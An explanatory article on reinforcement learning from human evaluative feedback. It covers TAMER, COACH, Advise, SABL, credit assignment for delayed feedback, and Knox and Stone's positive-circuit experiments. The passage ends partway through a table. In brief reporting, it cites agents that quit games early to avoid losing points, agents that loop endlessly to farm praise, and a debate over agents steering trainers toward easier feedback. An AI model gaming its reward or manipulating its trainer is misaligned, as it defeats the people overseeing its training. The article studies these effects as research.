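# Training reinforcement learning agents with human approval, disapproval and emotional reactions

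## Learning from human approval and disapproval: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, which may be software or a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent chooses actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces these numbers before learning starts. A person can instead provide some or all of the rewards by watching the agent and signalling approval or disapproval with a button, a spoken "good" or a rating. Some researchers also try to infer this judgment from the person's face or from electrical activity in the brain.

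### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts on square 1 of a corridor with five squares, numbered from left to right, and its charger is on square 5. Each square is a *state*, and in every state the robot has two *actions*, left and right. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing between them, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin on every square". *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) defines a policy as the probability of each action in each state. The programmer sets the *task reward*, which here is 1 for the step onto the charger, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step.

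The robot aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* (γ), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, one two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always goes right from square 1 collects 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. From square 3, going right gives a return of 0.9, while going left and then turning back gives about 0.73. With γ = 0, the robot would count only the immediate reward, so on squares 1 to 3 it would have no reason to prefer either direction.

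At the start the robot has none of these values and must estimate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, "max" picks the action a′ with the highest estimate in that state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose every estimate begins at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot wanders until it happens on the charger, and only the estimate for "right on square 4" changes, rising to 0.5. On the next run, as the robot steps from square 3 to square 4, the estimate for "right on square 3" rises to 0.225. If the later runs go straight to the charger, the effect of the reward moves back one square per run. The robot therefore has to finish four runs before its estimates favour going right on square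 1, whereas a person in the corridor could have said "good" after the first step.

### Why use a person's judgment

This corridor doesn't need a human trainer, since the task reward takes one line of code. Rewards for other goals are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula should be. A rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Some goals also differ from one household to the next. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making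 AIs* mentions how much dressing people want on their salad, which no manufacturer can program into a robot in advance.

Even where a good formula for the reward exists, the reward may come too seldom to help much. In chess it comes at the end of the game. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player gets 100 points for solving the first room, which takes a long series of correct moves. A human trainer can approve one of those moves, such as a jump over a skull, as soon as it happens.

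A trainer also need not be good at the task. The Gradient compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athletes but can still tell them what they did well. In an experiment reported in *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained an agent to play Atari Bowling by reacting to what they saw on the screen. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents often scored higher than the people who had trained them. Several ordinary reinforcement learning systems had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after training times on the order of days. This is only one game, chosen because it gives other methods trouble, but it shows that the trainer's skill does not have to limit the agent's.

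Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that when a simulated robot has many joints and an unfamiliar body, people struggle to say whether any single movement was good. Using a human judge also doesn't eliminate the kind of loopholes found in badly written formulas. Kaufmann and colleagues report a debate over whether agents might learn to exploit mistakes in human judgment, or to steer the trainer towards feedback that is easier to earn.

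### Kinds of human input

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgment of how good the agent's behaviour is. People can also teach an agent in several other ways, all of which could be used in the corridor.

| Kind of input | What the person does | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Judges what the agent has done | Says "bad" after the robot steps left |
| Correction | Gives the action the agent should have taken | Says "you should have gone right" after the robot steps left |
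| Instruction | Gives the next action in advance | Says "go right" before the robot moves |
| Demonstration | Carries out the task | Steers the robot to the charger with a joystick |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two stretches of behaviour | Watches recordings of two runs and picks the more direct one |

Najar and Chetouani mainly distinguish demonstrations, which require the person to carry out the task, from everything else, which they call advice. They also complain about the vocabulary, with some reason, since some papers use "feedback" only for evaluations and others use it for corrections too.

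Disapproval and correction can carry very different amounts of information. If a robot can only step left or right, "bad" after a step to the left is as useful as a correction, because the only other option is right. If the robot had fifty possible movements, "bad" would rule out one of them, while a correction would identify the correct one. Feedback can also refer to different things. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating teaching signals as interchangeable, since a person may be reacting to a particular action, a goal the agent has misread, or help that goes further than the person wants.

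Evaluative feedback takes several forms. Najar and Chetouani list numbers between −1 and 1, a choice of −1 or 1, the labels "correct" and "wrong", and praise with no negative counterpart, such as "Bravo!". Kaufmann and colleagues note that a rating of a single action has no reference point, so the trainer has to keep a steady standard. In a comparison, each item is the reference point for the other, provided that the two are comparable. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from real people. They found ratings, preferences, corrections and demonstrations, and some studies that combined them.

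Chatbot developers rely on human comparisons, in a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) summarizes how this worked for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs in pairs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to raise its predicted score. The method is closely related to training by evaluative feedback, except that people compare finished texts instead of reacting to an agent as it acts.

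### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is given on purpose, for instance by pressing a button. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the person did not mean as instruction but that a system treats as a judgment. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give facial expressions and speech not directed at the agent as examples. They imagine a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep their things. An owner who says "not in there" as the robot puts away a cup is giving explicit feedback, while a wince is implicit feedback if a camera records it.

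Whether feedback is explicit depends on the trainer's intention, not on the channel. A trainer who smiles at a camera to reward a robot, for example, is giving explicit feedback through a facial expression.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that explicit information is the easiest to learn from, while implicit information is often much more readily available. Frowning, for example, takes no extra effort, but a person may be frowning at the robot, the glare from a window or an email, and software has to infer which. Signals from cameras and brain-computer interfaces go through statistical or AI-based analysis before they become a reward. Coroiu and colleagues point out that such heavy processing makes it harder to isolate what shaped the final score.

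In this field, "emotional feedback" means the trainer's emotion read as a signal. For example, a program might classify the trainer's expression as a smile and pass the agent a +1. The agent does not need emotions of its own for this to work, and research on building emotion-like states into agents is a separate subject. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events leading up to it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal as one that makes them more likely to recur. Turing added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

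### From clickers to deep learning

Animal trainers used signals of this kind before most programmers did. In 1951 the psychologist B. F. Skinner advised readers of *Scientific American* to mark a desired behaviour with a sound, since food may arrive too late, and to pair the sound with food beforehand. A year later he took 20 minutes to teach a Dalmatian to jump up a wall, using a camera flash instead of a sound. *Function matters*, a review of clicker training, describes this history and reports that in four of five controlled studies animals learned no faster when a click came with the food. The method was therefore more an inspiration for computer scientists than a proven technique. Turing had already tried rewards and punishments on a machine, and taught it "a few things" by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Around 2000, researchers returned to the idea in work on toys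 and animation. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer applied pet-training techniques to robots in a Sony patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, and Blumberg (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, presented an animated dog that people could train with the clicker method. Cobot, a program that learned from its users in an online chat community, dates from the same years. Researchers later developed two algorithms for human trainers, TAMER in 2009 and COACH in 2017. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this line of work with the recognition that human feedback differs from task reward. Also in 2017, Warnell and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to let agents learn from human judgments in video games, with raw screen images as input.

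### More steps than a person can judge

The corridor robot needs a few dozen steps, but an agent that learns a video game by ordinary reinforcement learning may need millions of training samples, according to Zhang and colleagues, or tens of millions of video frames, according to Warnell and colleagues. A person who judged one step per second without a break would need about 2,800 hours for ten million steps. Christiano and colleagues call the direct use of human feedback as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for such systems. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the agent would have to stop and wait for each reply, and that people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores.

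Turing saw a more basic limit. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. This matters little in the corridor, where the robot has a two-way choice on each of four squares, so four well-placed judgments are enough. A task with a thousand unrelated two-way choices would take a thousand judgments, and most interesting tasks have far more states than that.

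The way around the limit is to apply each judgment to more than one step. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer, and let the agent learn from the predictions, so people had to judge less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. The agent still ran through millions of steps in a simulator. Warnell and colleagues also cut the number of steps, to a few thousand, partly by training the agent's network to compress images of the Bowling screen from random play before the human training began. Both methods depend on the network generalizing from one situation to similar ones, and both still need people, whose time costs money and whose answers vary. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that such difficulties may explain why many studies test new algorithms on feedback simulated by a program.

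## What a trainer's "good" or "bad" tells a learning algorithm

Suppose the corridor robot is on square 3 and steps to the right, and its trainer presses a button marked "good". The program receives a number, usually +1, which it must use to change the robot's behaviour. Researchers have built algorithms on four interpretations of that number. It can be ordinary reward, which the robot adds up over time, a complete judgement of the step, a sign that the step was better than the robot's usual behaviour, or fallible evidence that the step was correct. The choice of interpretation affects what the robot learns and how often the trainer has to press the button.

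### Feedback as reward to add up

The simplest approach keeps Q-learning as it is but replaces the task reward r with the trainer's signal h, so that each estimate Q(s, a) moves towards h + γ max Q(s′, a′). If the task also has its own reward, the program can use r + h instead. Najar and Chetouani call this reward shaping. Cobot learned from its users this way, as did an agent in Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal's virtual kitchen.

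The best argument for the approach is that the trainer has less to specify. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a far-sighted agent can learn from a reward that describes only the goal. The trainer would press "good" only when the robot reached the charger, and the robot would work out the steps by itself. In a larger building, it might find a shorter route than the trainer knew. If something blocked that route, it could look for another, because the reward would still mark the same goal.

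In practice trainers also reward the steps along the way, and then the sum can lead the robot astray. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the charger and −0.5 for each step away from it, and the run ends at the charger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that walks straight there from square 1 collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ ≈ 3.9.

A robot that steps right, then left, then right again for ever collects

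1 − 0.5(0.99) + 0.99² − 0.5(0.99³) + … = (1 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.

The robot that maximizes the sum therefore never finishes, because each round trip adds half a point before discounting, while reaching the charger ends the reward. This happens even though the trainer said "good" only after good steps and "bad" only after bad ones.

On square 4, turning back and continuing the loop is worth about 24.6, so a bonus at the charger would help only if the trainer pressed "good" about 25 times for the last step. Making each "bad" as strong as each "good" would work better, since a round trip would then earn nothing. Lowering the discount factor below about 0.82 also works, because the robot on square 4 then gains more by finishing than by turning back. At a discount factor of 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards on every square, +1 and −0.5, and walks to the charger.

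Knox and Stone call a loop of this kind a *positive circuit*. Programmers had already met such loops in rewards they wrote themselves, but they can check that no loop gives a net gain in reward. A trainer reacting in real time can hardly do the same. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) explain that if only the final state matters, every route to it must give the same total reward. The punishment for an action that creates a problem must then outweigh all the praise the agent will get for limiting the damage.

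Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues had the same problem in *Policy Shaping*, where they added a simulated trainer's signals to the task reward of two small video games. When the feedback was infrequent or often wrong, the agent could get stuck in an infinite loop. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came close enough to drive it away.

### Feedback as a complete verdict: TAMER

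A trainer who says "good" has usually thought ahead. The step to the right deserves praise because it leads to the charger, so the praise already takes the future into account, and an agent that adds up future praise as well counts the future twice. This is the reasoning behind TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

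Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in state s, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. The first line is the Q-learning rule with a discount factor of 0. Learning then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, which is easier to solve than estimating long-term returns.

In the corridor, if α is 0.5, one "good" for stepping right on square 3 raises the prediction for that step from 0 to 0.5. The prediction for stepping left is still 0, so the robot will step right the next time it stands there. With the task reward alone, this preference took several runs to spread back from the charger. When the agent acts quickly, the trainer's reaction time makes it unclear which step the trainer meant, and the program has to work it out.

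Most tasks have too many states to learn a separate prediction for each. TAMER therefore describes states and actions by a list of features and learns a weight for each feature. For Tetris, Knox and Stone used features of the board and described each move by how it changed them. The prediction is the weighted sum of those changes. After each signal, the program adjusts each weight in proportion to the prediction error and its feature's change, so one "bad" lowers the prediction for many similar moves.

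The agent usually needs no random exploration. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) explains that criticism leads the agent to try other actions, because a "bad" eventually lowers its prediction for one action below its prediction for another. This works only if the trainer knows which actions are good. Without random exploration, the agent may never try a better move that the trainer hasn't thought of.

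TAMER's dependence on the trainer is also its main drawback. The agent learns which actions earn approval, but nothing about the goal behind them. If someone puts a box in the robot's way, the trainer has to teach it the detour. Knox and Stone later described this as forcing the trainer to micromanage. A far-sighted agent might need much less feedback, so it was worth testing whether one could learn from people's signals.

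### Changing the discount factor

In their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone first examined how positive human feedback is. Thomaz and Breazeal had found that 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of a session, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone added data from 46 trainers in their own earlier studies, 27 teaching Tetris and 19 teaching a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game, but their trainers still gave them more praise than criticism.

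Praise of this kind makes positive circuits likely. To test this, Knox and Stone took the feedback models of the 19 hill-climbing trainers and had a program learn from each of them at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 1, none of the agents trained on the 19 models ever reached the top within the 400-step limit. At 0.99, the agents trained on 18 of the models also never reached it. The failing agents earned more predicted approval per run than the agents that reached the top. However, these trainers had originally taught short-sighted TAMER agents and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead.

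Knox and Stone therefore ran four experiments with live trainers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each trainer used two keys, worth +1 and −1, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps, at about 0.8 seconds per step. The robot ran a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which predicts the trainer's feedback as TAMER does but then calculates the long-term sum of those predictions for every cell. It repeated this calculation about 40 times per step, so the robot almost always chose the best action given its current predictions. Any failure would then come from the objective rather than from slow learning.

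| Experiment | Discount factors | What happened at the goal | Trainers analysed (per condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task that ends | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | The run ended | 42 (7–10) |
| Task that continues | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | The robot went back to the start and kept collecting reward | 107 (20–23) |
| Local planning | 0.99 | Both versions | 59 (18–22) |
| Maze with a pit | 0.99 | Both versions | 59 (14–16) |

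In the task that ended at the water, agents did worse as the discount factor rose. More of them reached the water five times with a discount factor of 0 than with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but the groups of eight and ten trainers were too small to detect anything but a large difference. Knox and Stone also searched the 42 models of trainers' feedback for loops that gave a positive total reward, and found at least one such loop in 35 of them.

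The trainers tried to adapt. All trainers in the group with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly positive feedback, whereas most of those with 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. A robot that receives only punishment gets less of it by finishing quickly, but training this way is unnatural and works only if every way of ending the run is a success.

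Knox and Stone's remedy was to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. In the corridor, the robot reappears on square 1 when it steps onto the charger and continues to collect feedback. Always walking to the right then earns +1 on every step forever, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Stepping back and forth is still worth 25, so the robot keeps walking to the charger. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the best policy, so a trainer who is uniformly generous does no harm.

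This worked in the maze as well. In the continuing version, success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1, and the highest was at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward. They then tested the successful robots further. Of the 19 trained at 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten test cells off the shortest route. When an obstacle blocked that route, 9 of the 19 still reached the water. Only one of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at lower values. The far-sighted robots had evidently learned something about where the water was, although they may also have visited more of the maze during training.

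The success depended on recalculating the value of every cell, which is possible with 30 cells but not in most real tasks. In a third experiment, the planner searched only routes starting from the robot's current position, and the median number of steps before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone again attribute the delay to praise. The trainer's generous feedback gives cells near the robot positive values while distant cells stay at 0, so the robot prefers to stay where it has been. With this planner, the continuing version did no better than the version that ended.

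The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water, so that constant punishment would drive the robot into the pit. The robot again did best with the full planner in the continuing version. In the version that ended, the local planner beat the full one, apparently because a weaker planner is less likely to find loops that yield reward.

Far-sighted learning from human reward worked when the task appeared to continue after the goal, the discount factor was high but below 1, and the agent could plan over the whole task. Few practical systems meet the last condition. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for present applications and further research on far-sighted learning. They tested only one small maze and one hill-climbing task, but their reasoning about positive circuits applies to any task with an end and a loop that earns net praise.

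### Feedback as an estimate of the advantage: COACH

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback however well the agent is doing. A parent who applauds a child's first steps does not applaud them a year later, and trainers of agents seem to behave similarly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people tended to praise a step if the agent had behaved badly before, and to criticize the same step if it had behaved well. They propose that feedback estimates the advantage:

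A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive for actions that are better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative for worse ones.

In the corridor with its original task reward, the robot receives 1 at the charger, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot always goes right, except on square 3, where it is still learning.

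| Chance of going right on square 3 | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.17 |

A step to the right deserves less praise as the robot masters it, while a step to the left still deserves criticism. An action's advantage can also change sign. The second-best of three actions has a positive advantage when the agent habitually takes the worst one, but a negative advantage once the agent has learned the best one. A trainer can therefore praise a rough attempt at first and reject it later, as animal trainers do, without contradicting the model.

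MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The agent's policy has adjustable parameters θ, and each signal f changes them directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action the agent took, and the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more probable. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them in the opposite direction, and stronger feedback moves them further. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same rule, but where COACH uses the trainer's feedback, they use an advantage estimate that a second component, the critic, learns from rewards.

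Suppose the robot on square 3 has one preference number for each direction, converts the two into probabilities with softmax, and uses α = 1. It starts with a 50% probability of going right. One "good" for going right raises this to 73%, a second to 82%, and a third to 87%. Each "good" adds less than the last because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more certain.

The "convergent" in the name refers to a mathematical result. If the average feedback for each action equals Q(s, a), or Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for all actions in that state, the updates follow the gradient of the expected discounted return and reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different one might be better. To give such feedback, the trainer would have to know the long-term value of each action under the agent's current policy, which MacGlashan and colleagues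 admit would require looking inside the agent. Real trainers can only estimate the policy by watching the agent. The result also concerns the basic rule above, but on a physical robot MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that allows for the trainer's delay and changes the action preferences directly.

The freedom to subtract a constant means that a trainer who adds the same extra praise to every action in a state does not bias COACH, even in a task that ends. But this holds only on average over many signals. Suppose a trainer praises everything, and the robot happens to step left first. One press raises its probability of going left to 73%, and a short session may not contain enough feedback to undo the increase.

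### Feedback as a noisy label: policy shaping

All the methods so far need a number, and the word "good" does not come with one. When Griffith and colleagues converted feedback into reward for comparison, they had to try values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, and the best choice differed from game to game. Their own algorithm, *Advise*, avoids the conversion. It treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C, the trainer's consistency. If D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, then

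P(right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, if the action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any labels arrive. With a consistency of 0.8, a "right" label is four times as likely for a right action as for a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds by four. Two of them give odds of 16 to 1:

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

A "wrong" label divides the odds by four, so three "right" labels and one "wrong" also give a probability of 0.94. If exactly one action in each state is right, as Griffith and colleagues assume, labels for one action are also evidence about the others.

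This approach is called *policy shaping* because the labels act on the policy, not the reward. (MacGlashan and colleagues use the term differently, for the training strategy of praising a rough attempt and rejecting it later.) The agent learns from the task reward as usual. To choose an action, it multiplies each action's probability from its own experience by the probability from the labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If experience gives the action "right" a probability of 0.4 and the labels give it 0.94, the combined probability is about 0.91. Where there are no labels, the agent relies on its experience alone.

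The formula also shows how much a trainer's consistency matters. A trainer with a consistency of 0.8 needs to give two more "right" than "wrong" labels to reach a probability of 0.94. At 0.55 the trainer would need a surplus of 14, and at 0.5 the labels carry no information. Even a trainer who is usually wrong is informative if the program accounts for the errors. Any consistency other than 0.5 will identify the best action given enough time, as Griffith and colleagues note, but human trainers rarely have that long.

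The calculation treats the trainer's errors as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges a situation once may well misjudge it again, so a second "right" from the same person should get less than full weight. The program also needs a value for C before it starts. Cederborg and colleagues chose 0.7 for their human teachers. Too low a value wastes good feedback, while too high a value can make a mistake hard to correct, particularly when labels are rare.

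The original Advise also keeps a separate count for every state and action, so it learns nothing about one square from a label on the next. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that generalizes from labelled situations to similar ones. In simulation, this version matched or outperformed the alternatives on average.

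### When the trainer stops praising a mastered action

Suppose the robot now steps right on square 3 every time, and the satisfied trainer stops pressing the button. The four approaches respond differently.

If the program adds up feedback as reward, it counts silence as 0, and the mastered step loses value compared with anything the trainer still rewards. A trainer might ignore routine steps but say "good" when the robot recovers from a mistake. A step back followed by a step forward then earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, more than the 0 earned by a flawless run. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that Cobot's researchers reported difficulties as their users' feedback diminished.

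TAMER's response to silence depends on the version. The 2009 version skips the update when the trainer is silent, so the prediction doesn't change and the robot keeps stepping right. The version used in the 2014 maze experiments updates its predictions at every step and counts silence as 0. With α = 0.5, a prediction of 1 would fall to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards 0. If the trainer had criticized steps to the left, the robot would still go right, because its prediction for left would be negative. If it had never tried going left, the two predictions would end up about equal.

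Weak praise can make a robot trained with TAMER less likely to repeat a correct action than no praise would. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, giving many rapid presses that added up to a large reward. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it with a single press. The robot then drove forward. TAMER had predicted a larger reward for staying still, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

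COACH also works when the trainer is silent. Silence is a signal of 0, which leaves the policy unchanged, and the advantage model predicts that praise for an action will fade once the agent has mastered it. The trainer can therefore concentrate on whatever still needs work, without having to tell the agent that training is over.

With Advise, the count and the probability also stay where they were, at 0.94 in the example. Advise adapts slowly if the trainer's standards rise, because it treats earlier praise as permanent evidence about the action. If the trainer has called an action "right" ten times because it was an improvement, and now wants something better, it would take ten "wrong" labels just to bring the probability back to 0.5. COACH would start to reduce the action's probability at the first "bad".

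## Coping with late, missing and ending feedback

In the corridor examples so far, the program knew which step each "good" or "bad" referred to. Real trainers react after a delay, give no feedback on many steps and eventually stop giving it altogether.

### Which step did the trainer mean?

If the agent acts slowly, the trainer can judge each action before the next one begins. Knox and Stone ran Tetris at less than one action per second, so their trainers could easily label individual moves. At several actions per second, trainers can't do this, and the program has to work out which past action a signal refers to, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

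TAMER treats the trainer's delay as random. The designer picks a probability distribution for it, and the weight of a past step is the probability that the delay falls in that step's time window. For a press at time t and a step that lasted from t₁ to t₂,

weight = P(t − t₂ < delay < t − t₁)

Warnell and colleagues assumed that delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. If the corridor robot takes two steps per second, a step wholly inside this 3.8-second interval gets a weight of 0.5 / 3.8, or about 0.13. If the trainer presses the button just as a step ends, that step gets only 0.3 / 3.8, or about 0.08, because nobody reacts within 0.2 seconds. The seven steps before it get 0.13 each, and earlier ones get nothing. A press in the middle of a step can affect nine steps, with smaller weights for the first and last.

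The weight scales the correction to each prediction. With α = 0.5, a "good" that would raise one prediction from 0 to 0.5 now raises seven of them by about 0.07. If the trainer says "bad" because of a single step to the left, 87% of the blame falls on other steps. The method therefore relies on repetition. The offending step is in the window every time, while its neighbours vary, so over many presses it accumulates the most blame. If the agent always does the same things in the same order, the program cannot tell which of them caused the feedback.

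A narrower delay distribution assigns less of each press's credit to steps the trainer didn't mean. For a simulated car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which gives a fully covered step a weight of about 0.38. But if a trainer takes a second to react, the step they meant gets no weight.

A simpler option is to shift all feedback back by a fixed delay. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) let trainers rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. After trying out delays on themselves, they shifted the ratings by two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. This works well for continuous ratings because neighbouring steps usually deserve similar ratings. It works less well for single presses, because if the delay is set to one second and the trainer takes 1.6, the whole press is assigned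 to the wrong step. With a consistently slow trainer, this happens every time.

Both methods apply feedback only to earlier actions, although Thomaz and Breazeal found that people also give rewards in anticipation of a good action. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, instead applied each press to the decisions that followed it, with decreasing strength. Their simulated robot arm made 33 decisions per second, far more than anyone could judge separately. Applying feedback to later decisions makes sense only if the behaviour changes slowly.

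### What silence means

A trainer may say nothing because the action was too ordinary to praise or too poor to reward, or because the trainer has looked away or left. The first TAMER agents skipped the update during silence because Knox and Stone could not rule out that the trainer had stopped watching. Skipping these updates is safe, but it discards information if the trainer's silences follow a pattern.

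Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, looked for such patterns. Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues called a trainer *balanced* if they responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. A *reward-focused* trainer did so only for correct actions, and a *punishment-focused* trainer only for incorrect ones.

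| Strategy | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Chance that an action met with silence was correct | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions on Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 50% | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 14% | 86% | 14% | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 86% | 14% | 86% | 6 | 4 |

The session counts are from the studies, which also included 13 sessions with little feedback of any kind. The percentages are an illustration based on Loftin and colleagues' probability model, for a trainer who misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of the actions they usually respond to and 90% of the others. The action is assumed to have been equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

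The volunteers included members of two online dog-training communities, and many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Most paid workers on Mechanical Turk rewarded good behaviour and punished bad, whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. A program therefore can't treat silence as meaning the same thing from everyone.

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) must be given the trainer's strategy in advance. Like Advise, it tracks the probability that each action is correct, but it can also update this probability when the trainer stays silent. With a reward-focused trainer, each silence divides the odds that the action is correct by about six. A second version, I-SABL, infers the strategy. It starts with situations in which explicit feedback has already made the correct action fairly clear, and estimates how often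 the trainer stays silent after correct and incorrect actions. It uses these estimates to interpret the other silences, and repeats both steps until the result stops changing.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the complete behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged feedback as numbers. SABL assumed a balanced trainer here and so ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from treating feedback as evidence. In the second study, which tested the use of silence, I-SABL learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only 26 people completed a session in that study, and most sessions were reward-focused, which favours I-SABL. In simulations with a balanced trainer, the two versions did about equally well, so inferring the trainer's strategy seems to do little harm. But when SABL wrongly assumed that a reward-focused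 simulated trainer was punishment-focused, it failed to learn the correct policy in most runs.

Trainers who leave remain a problem. Suppose a reward-focused trainer says "good" three times when the robot steps right on square 3, and then leaves. Each "good" multiplies the odds by 19, but five silences are enough for SABL to favour going left. I-SABL could revise its estimate of the trainer's strategy, but it assumes a single strategy for the whole session, so the later silences would distort how it interprets the earlier ones. Loftin and colleagues avoided this by asking trainers to press a button when they had finished.

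### Combining human feedback with task reward

If the task has its own reward, the agent can keep learning without the trainer. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways of combining task reward (called MDP reward in the paper) with a model Ĥ of the trainer's feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) examined four of the more successful ones. In each, a number β sets how much influence Ĥ has.

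| Method | Usual choice of action | What the estimates Q learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Highest Q | Task reward + βĤ |
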